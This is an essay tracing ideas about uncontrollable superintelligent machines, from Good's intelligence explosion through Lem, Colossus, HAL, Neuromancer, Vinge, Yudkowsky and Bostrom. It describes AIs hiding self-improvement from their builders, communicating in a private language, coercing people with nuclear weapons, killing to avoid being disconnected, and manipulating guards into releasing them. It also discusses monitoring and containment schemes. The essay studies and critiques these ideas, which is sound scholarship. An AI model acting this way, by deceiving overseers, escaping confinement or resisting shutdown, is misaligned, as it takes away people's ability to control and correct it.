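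The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made a similar point about the old saying that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the saying had "begun to wear thin" now that computers could play draughts and prove simple theorems. One of his examples was a proof that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. Schoolchildren usually learn to prove this by drawing a line down the middle of the triangle. The machine proof instead compares the triangle with its mirror image, and because the two match exactly, the angles must be equal. Good thought that some of these proofs were better than any the programmers would have found. Pappus of Alexandria had given this one some sixteen centuries earlier, but a program could produce it even if its programmer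 had never thought of it.

Learning systems since then fit Samuel's description even less well. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, started with the rules of chess but no human list of factors. It learned by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Samuel could look up how much weight his program gave to a factor he had named, but the numbers inside a large language model have no such labels.

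Samuel is right that machines have no will, but Wiener never said they had one. The bottle factory does its damage without a will, by carrying out a subsidiary intention of the kind Samuel describes. There is also no need to choose between magic and a mechanical view of people, because a machine without a will can still surprise its makers, as the weather surprises forecasters. Samuel's reply is more convincing as a statement about blame. If a program bankrupts a factory, the people who wrote and ran it should be held responsible.

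Samuel held to his view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s. Samuel praised its calm view of automation as level-headed. In his draft response, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers and judged his fears "largely unjustified". Two decades without a disaster supported Samuel's view, although computers in that period made few important decisions without people.

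In the same comments, Samuel explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because Wiener thought computers would always be far simpler than the brain. Samuel acknowledged that computers had since become much more complex, and in another draft (Samuel, 1981) he added that recent advances would have greatly increased Wiener's fears. He accepted that this reason for calm had weakened, but he remained calm himself and thought that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

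The two men were closer on that last point than their quarrel suggests. In the 1964 interview Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". He said that talk of robots taking over the earth was science fiction unless people decided to leave everything to the machine. Both men traced the danger to people, but Samuel concluded that there was no need to worry about computers, while Wiener worried about how people would use them.

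### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener's machines learned to play better, but people still designed them. Good asked what would happen when machines designed other machines. He first raised the idea in print in the early 1950s and developed it in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

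In his 1962 essay, Good suggested that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

The best-known version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so the intelligence explosion entered computing as something to hope for. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post, reprints the central passage, which makes the following argument:

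1. Suppose there is an ultraintelligent machine, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. The machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, on one condition about its docility.

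The first step is a supposition, so Good had to explain why anyone should expect it to come true. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which refutes his date but not his argument. He also thought that its designers would need to know more about the brain, or about thought, or both. They might not need to know everything, since in 1959 he had allowed that people might copy the structure of a brain without understanding it. He went further in a note to the 1962 essay, suggesting that we would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

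The second step is hard to deny, although designing a machine also takes experiments, materials and factories, which cleverness alone does not speed up much.

The third step has a gap, because a machine that surpasses any one person may still be less capable than the thousands of people who built it. One answer is to run many copies that work together, if there are enough computers.

The argument's weakest point is its fourth step, which does not follow from the third, although Gizmodo calls the argument "a simple and elegant proof". Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements may get smaller each time. Two series of machines with invented scores, both starting at 100, illustrate this. In the first, each machine scores 10 per cent more than the one before, so the tenth successor scores about 259 and the fiftieth about 11,700. In the second, the first successor gains 10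 points and each later gain is half the previous one, so the scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and never reach 120. Every machine in both series designs a better machine, but only the first series explodes. Even the first series would take a century to reach its fiftieth successor if each design took two years.

Good's argument also required improvements to stay large and come quickly, and he knew of reasons to doubt that they would. In 1962 he considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, though this was a bet rather than an argument. He also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

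In the 1958 lecture he suggested that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was close to a critical size, so people would go quickly from having no good machines to having many excellent ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

### "Docile enough"

The whole benefit of Good's last invention depends on his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A machine that honestly explains how to control it is already largely under control, so the condition assumes much of what people would want to secure. If the machine were not docile, its advice might be false. By Good's own argument, it would be far cleverer than the people checking that advice, and they would have no independent expert to consult.

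The explosion would also make Wiener's problem worse. Each new machine would probably decide faster and be harder to understand, which would move the waterworks from the first row of the table towards the third. Vinge quotes Good's forecast in *Technological Singularity*, but thought Good had not followed his idea to its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

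Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". John W. Campbell had described machines that build better machines in the 1930s, and Broderick (2012) notes that the philosopher David Chalmers has acknowledged those stories in writing about the idea. Good's contribution was to set out the idea in steps that a reader can dispute one at a time. Other writers of the period used the old stories mainly to set a mood. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune*, opened by citing the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster as fears that have always haunted the human race. Good treated science fiction as a source of hypotheses, and he soon became an adviser on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

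## Novels and films about machines beyond understanding, 1964 to 1984

In the 1960s most computers in popular fiction still had minds that an audience could follow. In the television series *Star Trek* (1966–1969), Captain Kirk defeats several of them by arguing, a method that works only on a machine whose reasoning he can follow. He convinces Landru, a computer that has ruled a planet for thousands of years, that it is harming its people, and it destroys itself. He tells Nomad, a probe that sterilises whatever it judges imperfect, that its own mistakes make it imperfect too. *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020) describes the method as talking to tyrannical computers until they commit suicide.

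A writer who invents a machine beyond human understanding still has to write its dialogue. Hipple quotes Vernor Vinge's complaint that stories about superhuman minds are hard to write because much of what happens in them would make no sense to ordinary people. The novelists of this period found ways around this. D. F. Jones gave his computers a language that nobody else could read, Stanisław Lem let his fall silent, and Frank Herbert set his story some ten thousand years after people had destroyed their computers.

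### Lem's black boxes

Lem, a Polish novelist and essayist, first approached the subject as theory in *Summa Technologiae*, a book of essays on where technology might lead. He wrote it in 1963, according to the *Summa technologiae* page on his official website, Lem.pl, and published it the following year. Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* describes it as the source of all his later work.

Lem starts from simple tools such as the hammer and the bow, which their users understood completely. Nobody in an industrial society understands every device, but somebody understands each one, so society as a whole still has the knowledge. Lem expected cybernetics to produce devices that no one understands. Each would be a "black box", meaning that engineers would know which outputs follow from which inputs but not what happens inside. In Forster's story people once understood the Machine and then lost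 the knowledge, whereas nobody ever understood Lem's black box.

Lem wanted such devices because he thought that a designer who writes out in advance everything a machine will do cannot make it more intelligent than himself. But a person can jump over a ditch without being able to write down the mathematics of the jump. Lem also described an experiment in which researchers fed powdered iron to a colony of ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, and then influenced their movements with a magnet, without needing to know how a ciliate works. He thought people might be able to build a superior intellect in the same way, from parts they did not understand, and judge it only by its results.

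He suggested that such an "intelligence amplifier" might multiply a person's intelligence much as a digger multiplies a worker's strength, reaching an IQ of 10,000, about a hundred times the average. The figure means little, because IQ tests rank people against one another.

Lem's black box is closer to a modern neural network than anything in the earlier stories, since nobody writes out the rules for either. He thought people would remain ignorant of its inner workings mainly because they had no need to know them, but one of his own examples suggests otherwise. The management theorist Stafford Beer had proposed a steelworks run by a self-regulating "brain", with a board of owners above it to make the general decisions. Lem pointed out that the brain would still make moral decisions, such as whether to lay off workers to keep the plant efficient. A worker who lost her job would have good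 reason to ask how the brain decided, even if the plant ran well.

Lem did not expect the machines to revolt. He considered that idea an old myth about the devil, retold in technical terms, and thought the real dangers would be ones nobody could yet imagine. He later admitted in *Lem's Opinion* that he had been wrong to expect artificial intelligence soon.

### The computer that lost interest

Lem returned to the subject in *Golem XIV*, which he wrote in the early 1970s, according to Lem.pl's *Votum separatum*, and published in full in 1981. The English version appears in his *Imaginary Magnitude* (1984). *Golem XIV* is written as a volume of lectures by a computer, with a foreword by an admiring MIT scientist and a hostile introduction by someone on the Pentagon's side.

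In the story, the United States spends decades building a computer to direct its military strategy. The designers build in obedience to the president and loyalty to the national interest instead of teaching it ethics. They want these traits to work like the urges evolution builds into animals, because people can change their opinions but not their urges. A professor warns that such a computer may come to question every principle its makers have given it, and may find a way around any it cannot oppose directly. Officials respond with a campaign to discredit him.

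The twelfth computer in the Golem series measures a general's IQ and then refuses to work with him. When Golem XIV is presented with the annual plans for nuclear attack, it announces its "total disinterest" in Pentagon doctrine and in America's place in the world. An even more powerful machine, Honest Annie, completes nine months of education and then stops answering. The government has spent $276 billion on these machines, which the foreword calls "luminal philosophers" because they compute with light.

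A witness at the inquiry says that "the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave". Wiener had made nearly the same argument about clever Greek slaves, but Lem's version does not require the machine to want freedom. Golem examines the purposes its makers gave it and finds them trivial. This is possible but not inevitable, since a person can understand exactly where a wish came from and still have it.

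Golem also hides from its builders that it has gradually become able to redesign itself. When a congressional committee asks about this, it replies that Daedalus did not tell King Minos what feathers and wax could do either. People therefore lose control of Golem before they realize it, but nothing terrible follows. Golem has no interest in power, continues to run on MIT's electricity, and gives lectures. The book treats losing control of a machine as separate from a takeover by machines, whereas most earlier fiction had combined the two.

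People do not understand Golem either, although it understands them well. It can model a listener so accurately that it knows well in advance what he will say. The editors leave most of its remarks out of the book, partly because nobody alive could follow them. In its early days at MIT, it would suddenly become too difficult to understand mid-conversation, which the scientists called its "escape". Later it learned to slow down and use images and parables.

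### Zones of silence

In a lecture about itself, Golem sets out a theory of intelligence that places the human brain at zero on a scale, with animals below it. If someone strengthened a human brain, its intelligence would rise for a while and then enter a "zone of silence", where the brain has grown too much to work as it did before but cannot yet work in a new way. Evolution cannot get a species across this zone, because an animal with a failing mind does not survive. Someone has to rebuild the brain from outside. Golem did this by dividing itself in two, so that one part could rebuild the other.

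Golem claims that a mind above the zone differs from ours as ours differs from a lemur's. This applies even to human geniuses, because exceptional members of a species stay close to the rest of it. Golem says "it is better to be an ordinary man than a genius chimpanzee". Honest Annie has crossed one more zone than Golem, and Golem finds her about as hard to talk to as people find Golem. More zones lie above hers, but Golem does not know how many.

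In this theory, no mind can know beforehand whether it will come out of a zone, because it can describe itself only with the means it has, and a reliable plan for the next level would need richer ones. Golem compares this to a club whose entrance fee is always more than the applicant has on him. Golem had prepared a program to revive itself if the crossing failed, but found out afterwards that the program could not have worked. It admits to having had "more luck than sense". Golem XIII entered the same zone by a worse route and got stuck, and the factory scrapped it as schizophrenic.

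If this is right, Good's intelligence explosion is a series of gambles. If each crossing has an 80% chance of success, a machine that attempts five has about a one in three chance of surviving them all (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

One reply is that a machine could send copies of itself and keep the original safe. Even if only one crossing in five succeeded, sending ten independent copies would give an 89 per cent chance that at least one got through (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Golem's objection that nobody can revive a mind that has disintegrated would not apply to a stored copy, which would not need reviving.

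Another difficulty with the copies is that somebody has to tell which of them succeeded. To humans, a mind that has surpassed their understanding may look just like one that has broken down. Golem XIII seemed mad, and when Annie stopped answering, officials suspected her builders of sabotage. The one clue Lem gives the humans is that Annie keeps working after they cut off her electricity. In a real case, people could give the machine problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding the factors of a very large number, but this would work only if the machine still answered.

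Golem also appeals to Gödel's theorem, the 1931 proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. The comparison is loose, because the theorem limits what a system can prove, and engineers often build things that they cannot prove will work. Golem insists that its own claim "can be precisely demonstrated", but as a fictional character it does not have to demonstrate it.

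Lem agreed with some of what he had Golem say. In Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, he explained that while writing the lectures he had concluded that a mind could exist without a personality. Golem goes further, holding that a personality gets in the way: "the more Intelligence in a mind, the less person in it". Lem did not share Golem's view that human emotions are superfluous.

Eventually Golem falls silent as well. According to *Golem XIV*, a reader's review by blauracke (2021), the book's afterword is dated 2047, and its human author believes that both machines somehow escaped their physical existence but can only speculate about what became of them. Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* calls this an "inexplicable departure from the human world".

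### A language nobody else can read

Lem mentions a best seller in Golem's world which warns that the American strategist may make a secret pact with a Russian computer and rule humanity. He presents it as a popular scare. The warning is close to the plot of *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, which Joseph Sargent filmed as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970).

In the film, Charles Forbin builds Colossus to control America's nuclear weapons, so that no human error can start a war. He seals it in a fortress that nobody can enter. As soon as it is working, it detects a similar Soviet system, Guardian, and asks for a link. The two computers begin by exchanging simple multiplications, which amuses the scientists. Within hours they have worked through all known mathematics and reached results new to everyone watching. They then settle on a common language, and the scientists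 can no longer read what they exchange.

The two governments cut the link because they fear the computers are trading secrets. According to Hipple, Colossus first searches the world's networks for another route to Guardian. When it finds none, each computer launches a missile at the other's country, and the governments restore the link.

The private language is the most memorable part of the story, but Forbin loses control because he has already given Colossus the missiles and made sure that nobody can switch it off. Even if a complete translation warned him what was coming, he would still have no way to stop it.

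The scientists may also have had two different problems. The computers' code may have been unreadable only because outsiders lacked the key, in which case a patient cryptographer might have broken it. Or the computers may have been discussing mathematics that no person could grasp, in which case even a perfect translation would have been of little use. The film suggests both possibilities without separating them.

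Colossus is perfectly clear when it talks to people. In its closing speech it says that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has done so. It offers to end famine and disease, and tells everyone to "obey me and live, or disobey and die". Like Williamson's humanoids, it carries out its instructions exactly. It predicts that Forbin will come to love it, and he answers "Never!" Hipple finds the prediction alarmingly believable and connects it with a long line of stories in which people submit to powerful machines as they would to gods.

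### HAL and its advisers

The most famous fictional computer of the period is HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with Arthur C. Clarke. HAL runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. It reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound, and the two astronauts on duty discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips. It kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation, and tries to keep the other astronaut, Dave Bowman, from getting back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory units one by one.

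Kubrick took technical advice from Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, and from I. J. Good. Minsky later recalled telling Kubrick that the brightly labelled set for HAL's interior was unrealistic, because a real computer would consist of plain boxes and would not need labels to identify their contents. He said Kubrick then had the set simplified. Good advised on supercomputers, but the usual accounts include little of what he told Kubrick. His paper on the ultraintelligent machine does not seem to have shaped the plot, since HAL never designs a better machine.

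Both men appear by name in the novel that Clarke published alongside the film. In the novel, Minsky and Good show in the 1980s how to generate neural networks automatically, so that people can grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops. Nobody would ever know the precise details of any one brain, and even if they did, the details would be "millions of times too complex for human understanding". This is a good description of an opaque system for 1968. In 1969, however, the real Minsky published a book with Seymour Papert on the limitations of simple neural networks.

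But HAL's breakdown is easy to understand in Clarke's novel, though the film leaves the motive open. Mission planners had ordered HAL to hide the real purpose of the voyage from Bowman and his colleague, and this conflicted with its basic task of giving accurate information. Someone who knew nothing about the inside of HAL's brain could still explain why it failed by reading its orders.

### A ban on thinking machines

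In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), people destroyed all intelligent computers long before the story begins, in a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad. The crusade left the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Many readers take its name as a tribute to Samuel Butler, whose Erewhonians also destroyed their machines.

Herbert gives the reason through an old woman in a powerful religious order, who explains that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but "that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". She does not blame a machine rebellion, and the machines may have been dangerous because they perfectly obeyed the people who controlled them. Kokotajlo expressed the same fear in 2026, when he described superintelligences that obey a handful of people. Prequels by Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson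 later told a more familiar story, in which the enemy is a tyrannical computer.

Herbert took the drawbacks of a ban seriously. His fictional society trains people called Mentats to do the work of computers. Its starship navigators rely on a drug that comes from a single planet, and much of the plot is a war over the supply. Other machinery is still legal. An assassin can send a small flying weapon into a bedroom, but someone hidden nearby has to steer it. An emperor and a few noble families rule nearly everyone else, so the ban has not made people free or equal.

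The commandment also has the same problem as the Erewhonians' dispute over the mangle. A pocket calculator imitates one small part of a human mind, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as a likeness. Herbert says little in this novel about which machines are forbidden. The commandment has worked for ten thousand years mainly because people treat it as religion, and a modern parliament could not easily give a law that status.

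### Police for AIs

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), AIs are licensed rather than banned. Companies may own them, but an agency called Turing registers them and keeps them from becoming too intelligent. One character says that every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead", and that Turing will wipe any that starts working out how to make itself smarter. The agency therefore intervenes at the third stage of Good's argument, where a machine begins to design a better one.

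An AI called Wintermute wants to merge with another, Neuromancer, but merging would break the rule. Wintermute cannot remove its own restraints, so it hires people to remove them, including a burnt-out hacker called Case. Three Turing agents arrest Case for conspiring to augment an artificial intelligence. Wintermute takes over nearby machines and uses them to kill the agents. At the end, a member of the family that owns both AIs speaks the password, and the AIs merge.

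The police fail partly because Wintermute does most of its work through people and companies, where an inspector watching only the computer would miss it. It moves money, gives orders and recruits staff, as any business does. The recorded mind of a dead hacker, who advises Case, says he cannot see how anyone would distinguish the parent company's moves from those the AI makes on its own.

The same conversation covers the legal status of AIs. Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship, but the company owns its software and the computer it runs on. The dead hacker finds this funny and says it is as if he owned Case's brain and knowledge while Case's thoughts had "Swiss citizenship". Gibson doesn't explain what rights the citizenship carries, and Turing can apparently still destroy Wintermute. But he saw that a legislature might give an AI legal status and still leave it as someone's property.

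Once the two AIs have merged, Case asks what has changed and learns that very little has, at least for him. Like Golem, the new mind has little interest in people. It spans the whole computer network and has detected another of its kind near Alpha Centauri.

### Where such a mind would come from

Later debate borrowed more images than arguments from these books. News reports that chatbots have invented a private language repeat the plot of the first half of *Colossus*, and opponents of AI now use "Butlerian jihad" as a slogan. Gibson's police were an early picture of an agency that licenses AI and watches for self-improvement. Like the people dealing with Lem's silent machines, a regulator would have to work out whether a system had failed or had stopped cooperating.

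The books are much vaguer about how a mind beyond understanding would come to exist. Colossus simply turns out to be more capable than Forbin intended. Clarke describes HAL's neural networks in a short passage. Gibson explains that Wintermute wants to merge because a member of the family built the compulsion into it, but not how anyone made it intelligent. Herbert's thinking machines are already gone when his story begins.

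Lem gives the fullest account in *Golem XIV*, where engineers stop designing each computer themselves and breed new ones inside a national network, mostly at night when it is quiet. They get through 65 generations in barely a decade, or about one every eight weeks. According to the hostile introduction, no system below a certain threshold can improve itself, much as a nuclear chain reaction has a threshold for growth. In a reactor, growth depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. After twenty rounds, a hundred fissions dwindle to about 12 if *k* is 0.9 but grow to about 670 if it is 1.1.

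The comparison shows how a small difference in design could separate a machine whose growth stops from one whose growth accelerates, as Good suggested when he wrote of a critical size. But physicists could estimate *k* from small piles of uranium and graphite before Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in 1942, while Lem's narrator says that theory predicted a corresponding "mass" for minds but that he cannot go into the details.

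## Singularity, superintelligence and attempts at proof, 1983 to 2021

### A wall across the future

Vernor Vinge's idea of the Singularity grew out of a rejected story. In the 1960s he published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with an artificially amplified mind, and he once tried to write a similar story about a human. John W. Campbell rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge, who also taught at San Diego State University, decided that the problem was the subject, because extending a trend in technology had led him to a character he could not imagine.

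Vinge turned this into a forecast in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He also complained that a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* includes both the forecast and the complaint.

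The mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for a point at which accelerating technology would end human affairs as we know them. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. In Vinge's version, the future becomes unknowable because something more intelligent than humans is making the decisions.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come from computers that "wake up", large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He based this range largely on the steady improvement of hardware. If superhuman intelligence never arrived, he wrote, that improvement would level off, leaving very powerful machines that never woke up.

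Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A *weakly* superhuman mind is like ours but faster. A *strongly* superhuman one is better in some way that speed cannot provide, and he asked whether a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level would produce any human insight. He thought even the weak kind would escape from confinement. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards would have more than 57,000 years in three of their weeks to devise "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. But time alone may not be enough if the prisoner has no tools and the guards ignore all advice.

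He also doubted that people could avoid building such a mind. Safety rules strict enough to work would make machines less capable, he argued, so competitors would build less restricted ones. A legal ban like the one in *Dune* would only ensure that somebody else built one first. This argument about incentives is weaker where rivals can inspect each other or where the technology needs rare equipment.

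Vinge suggested that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effect, as an "opaque wall across the future". Novelists have a special difficulty because they have to supply the words and plans that a forecaster can leave out. They can partly get around it by spending a month on a reply that a character gives in a second, or by deciding in advance that the character's plan will work. These tricks imitate a weakly superhuman mind fairly well, but they cannot give the character an idea that the author is unable to have.

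Some novels approach the Singularity indirectly. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) uses suspended time to carry its characters past it, and Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) shows it from outside, through people who remain essentially human.

Vinge sometimes claimed more than the writers' difficulty supports. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet he evidently thought people could know something about strongly superhuman minds, because he predicted in his 1993 paper that they would probably communicate at far higher rates than speech allows and that pieces of them might merge.

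### What a weaker player can predict

Later writers turned Vinge's difficulty into an argument about prediction. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose Bea scores better at chess than Ann against the same opponents.
2. Suppose also that Ann can name Bea's move in every position before Bea makes it.
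3. Ann could then face those opponents herself and play the moves she has named.
4. She would score as well as Bea, which contradicts the first step.

So Ann cannot name all of Bea's moves. Yampolskiy (2019) applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence in *Unpredictability of AI*. Anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any human.

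The argument is valid for chess, but it shows only that Ann must miss at least one move that matters. She might still predict 35 moves out of 40, because many are obvious recaptures or familiar opening moves.

It also assumes that Ann works without help and in limited time. A reader pointed out on the Arbital page that someone could in principle work through Deep Blue's program on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a minute, a person would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. A second computer running a copy of the program could do it at once. Engineers can likewise run a copy of an AI system and watch its output, but this shows them what it will do only in the situations they have tried.

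The third step can fail outside chess. In chess, anyone who can name a move can make it, but a patient can correctly predict that the surgeon will remove her appendix without being able to do it herself. For most activities, a prediction detailed enough to copy is much harder to make than one that is merely useful.

Results are often easier to predict than moves. Chess federations rate players with the Elo system, which converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. For a player rated *d* points above her opponent, the formula is:

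*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

If *d* is 800, the power of ten is 10⁻², or 0.01, and *E* is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 99 points. An onlooker can therefore predict the result with confidence without having any idea what the stronger player will do next.

Skill is unpredictable in a different way from noise. Suppose that before each of a champion's moves, an onlooker estimates the probability of each legal move, and a second player then picks moves at random with those probabilities. The onlooker's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but she should expect the champion to win and the second player to lose, because a champion's move that surprises her is probably a good one. Yampolskiy accepts this and quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the odd balance between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes.

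The Elo example doesn't help when nobody knows what game is being played. Federations calculate ratings from past games under fixed rules, and both players want checkmate. A new kind of machine has no such record, and people may be wrong about its goal. Even a reliable forecast may not be reassuring, since the weaker player in an 800-point mismatch can predict the result as well as an onlooker can.

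A weaker mind can also check some of a stronger one's work. Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8051. Trying the prime numbers in order, she would test 22 of them before reaching 83, which divides 8051. A quicker mind might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and get 83 × 97 at once. She can check that answer with one multiplication, without understanding how it was found. For a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, the search is far beyond an ordinary computer, but the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second.

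This works because the answer can be checked exactly and with little effort. But if a machine proposes an economic policy meant to make a country richer in thirty years, the test takes thirty years. Many tasks also have more than one acceptable answer. The number 8051 can be split into two smaller factors in only one way, but countless bridge designs will carry the traffic, and one of them might have a weakness that the inspectors did not think to test for. Checking also covers only the machine's answer, not what else it does while it has access to the network.

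### From robots as children to a theory of control

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had supplied much of the hardware reasoning behind Vinge's date. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated that imitating the retina would take about a billion calculations a second, and the whole brain about ten thousand times as many, or ten trillion. He expected supercomputers to reach that figure by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. He regarded intelligent robots as humanity's children and welcomed the prospect that they would take over from us.

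Supercomputers passed ten trillion calculations a second by 2002, and graphics cards for video games do so today. Moravec was too cautious about hardware, but reaching the figure did not by itself produce a mind. Vinge reported that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed widely about the figure. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected that single neurons were so powerful that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every eighteen months, the first gap would take about 15 years to close and the second about 50.

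Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the same predictions with alarm. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy described being impressed by a passage arguing that people might drift into depending on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. He then learned that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski's murders did not make the argument less reasonable, and Butler had made a similar one in 1863.

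Joy grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things from individual molecules. He thought all three were in some ways more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because they might copy themselves and small groups could use them without large factories or rare materials. He proposed that people abandon certain lines of research. Vinge's argument about competitors is an obvious difficulty for this plan. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected instead that Joy treated technology as if it developed on its own, without the laws, markets and protests that usually change its course.

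Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute on the subject in 2000, focused on what a superintelligent AI might want and whether anyone could confine it. In 2002 he played a confined AI in typed conversations with volunteers, who had to decide whether to release it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) cites these conversations as showing that an AI which only answers questions could still manipulate people. Some volunteers released him, but he held only a few conversations and kept them secret, so the evidence is thin and shows at most that a confined AI may persuade some people to release it.

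In 2008 Yudkowsky also debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether one project could suddenly leave everyone else behind. In the published exchange, they discuss an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving tools that its costs fall low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing this. The same question is a useful test of Good's intelligence explosion. Real companies also use their own products to improve their products and have not taken over the economy, so a believer has to explain what would be different about a machine that designs machines.

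Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments together in an academic book, and well-known scientists and executives soon repeated its warning. Bostrom relied on two main claims. The first was that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very clever machine need not be wise or kind. The second was that the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, are useful for many goals. In an example that Alfonseca and colleagues retell, a machine with the goal of maximising happiness destroys all life on earth and runs computer simulations of happy thoughts instead.

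Bostrom therefore needed the future to be partly predictable. In an earlier reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes, he doubted that everything beyond the Singularity would be unpredictable. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and thought its values would largely determine what the world became. People who fear superintelligence thus disagree about how predictable it would be, and anyone who holds that it will be completely unpredictable has no grounds for predicting that it will seize power.

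The book sorts possible safeguards into two classes. *Capability control* limits what the machine can do, for example by isolating it or setting tripwires that shut it down. *Motivation selection* is meant to give it acceptable goals, either by writing rules, as Asimov did, or by having it work out better ones. Bostrom found weaknesses in every method, but a weakness matters less if another safeguard covers it.

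In a 2002 article on threats to humanity's survival, Bostrom had also warned of a "good-story bias". People judge which futures are realistic partly from films and novels, which leave out dull outcomes. Few films end with everyone dying suddenly, without a fight or any survivors. Adding detail also makes a plot more convincing, although each added event makes it less likely. If ten independent plot turns each have a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is only about 35 per cent. The warning applies to *Superintelligence* too, which opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl as a servant before they know how to tame one.

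### Squirrels and prophets

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", that intelligence is made up of many kinds of thinking, which different minds combine in different ways, rather than a single scale on which a machine could surpass humans. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people could not do, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone, so on his view "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

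Kelly is right that one number cannot rank all minds. An Elo rating, for example, measures only chess. But one mind can still be ahead of another on every scale. Suppose one person scores 9, 4 and 7 out of ten for planning, persuasion and engineering, and another scores 3, 8 and 5. Neither is better at all three. A machine that scored 10, 9 and 8 would be better than both, however anyone weighted the scores. Bostrom's definition does not need a single scale because it compares minds across "practically every field".

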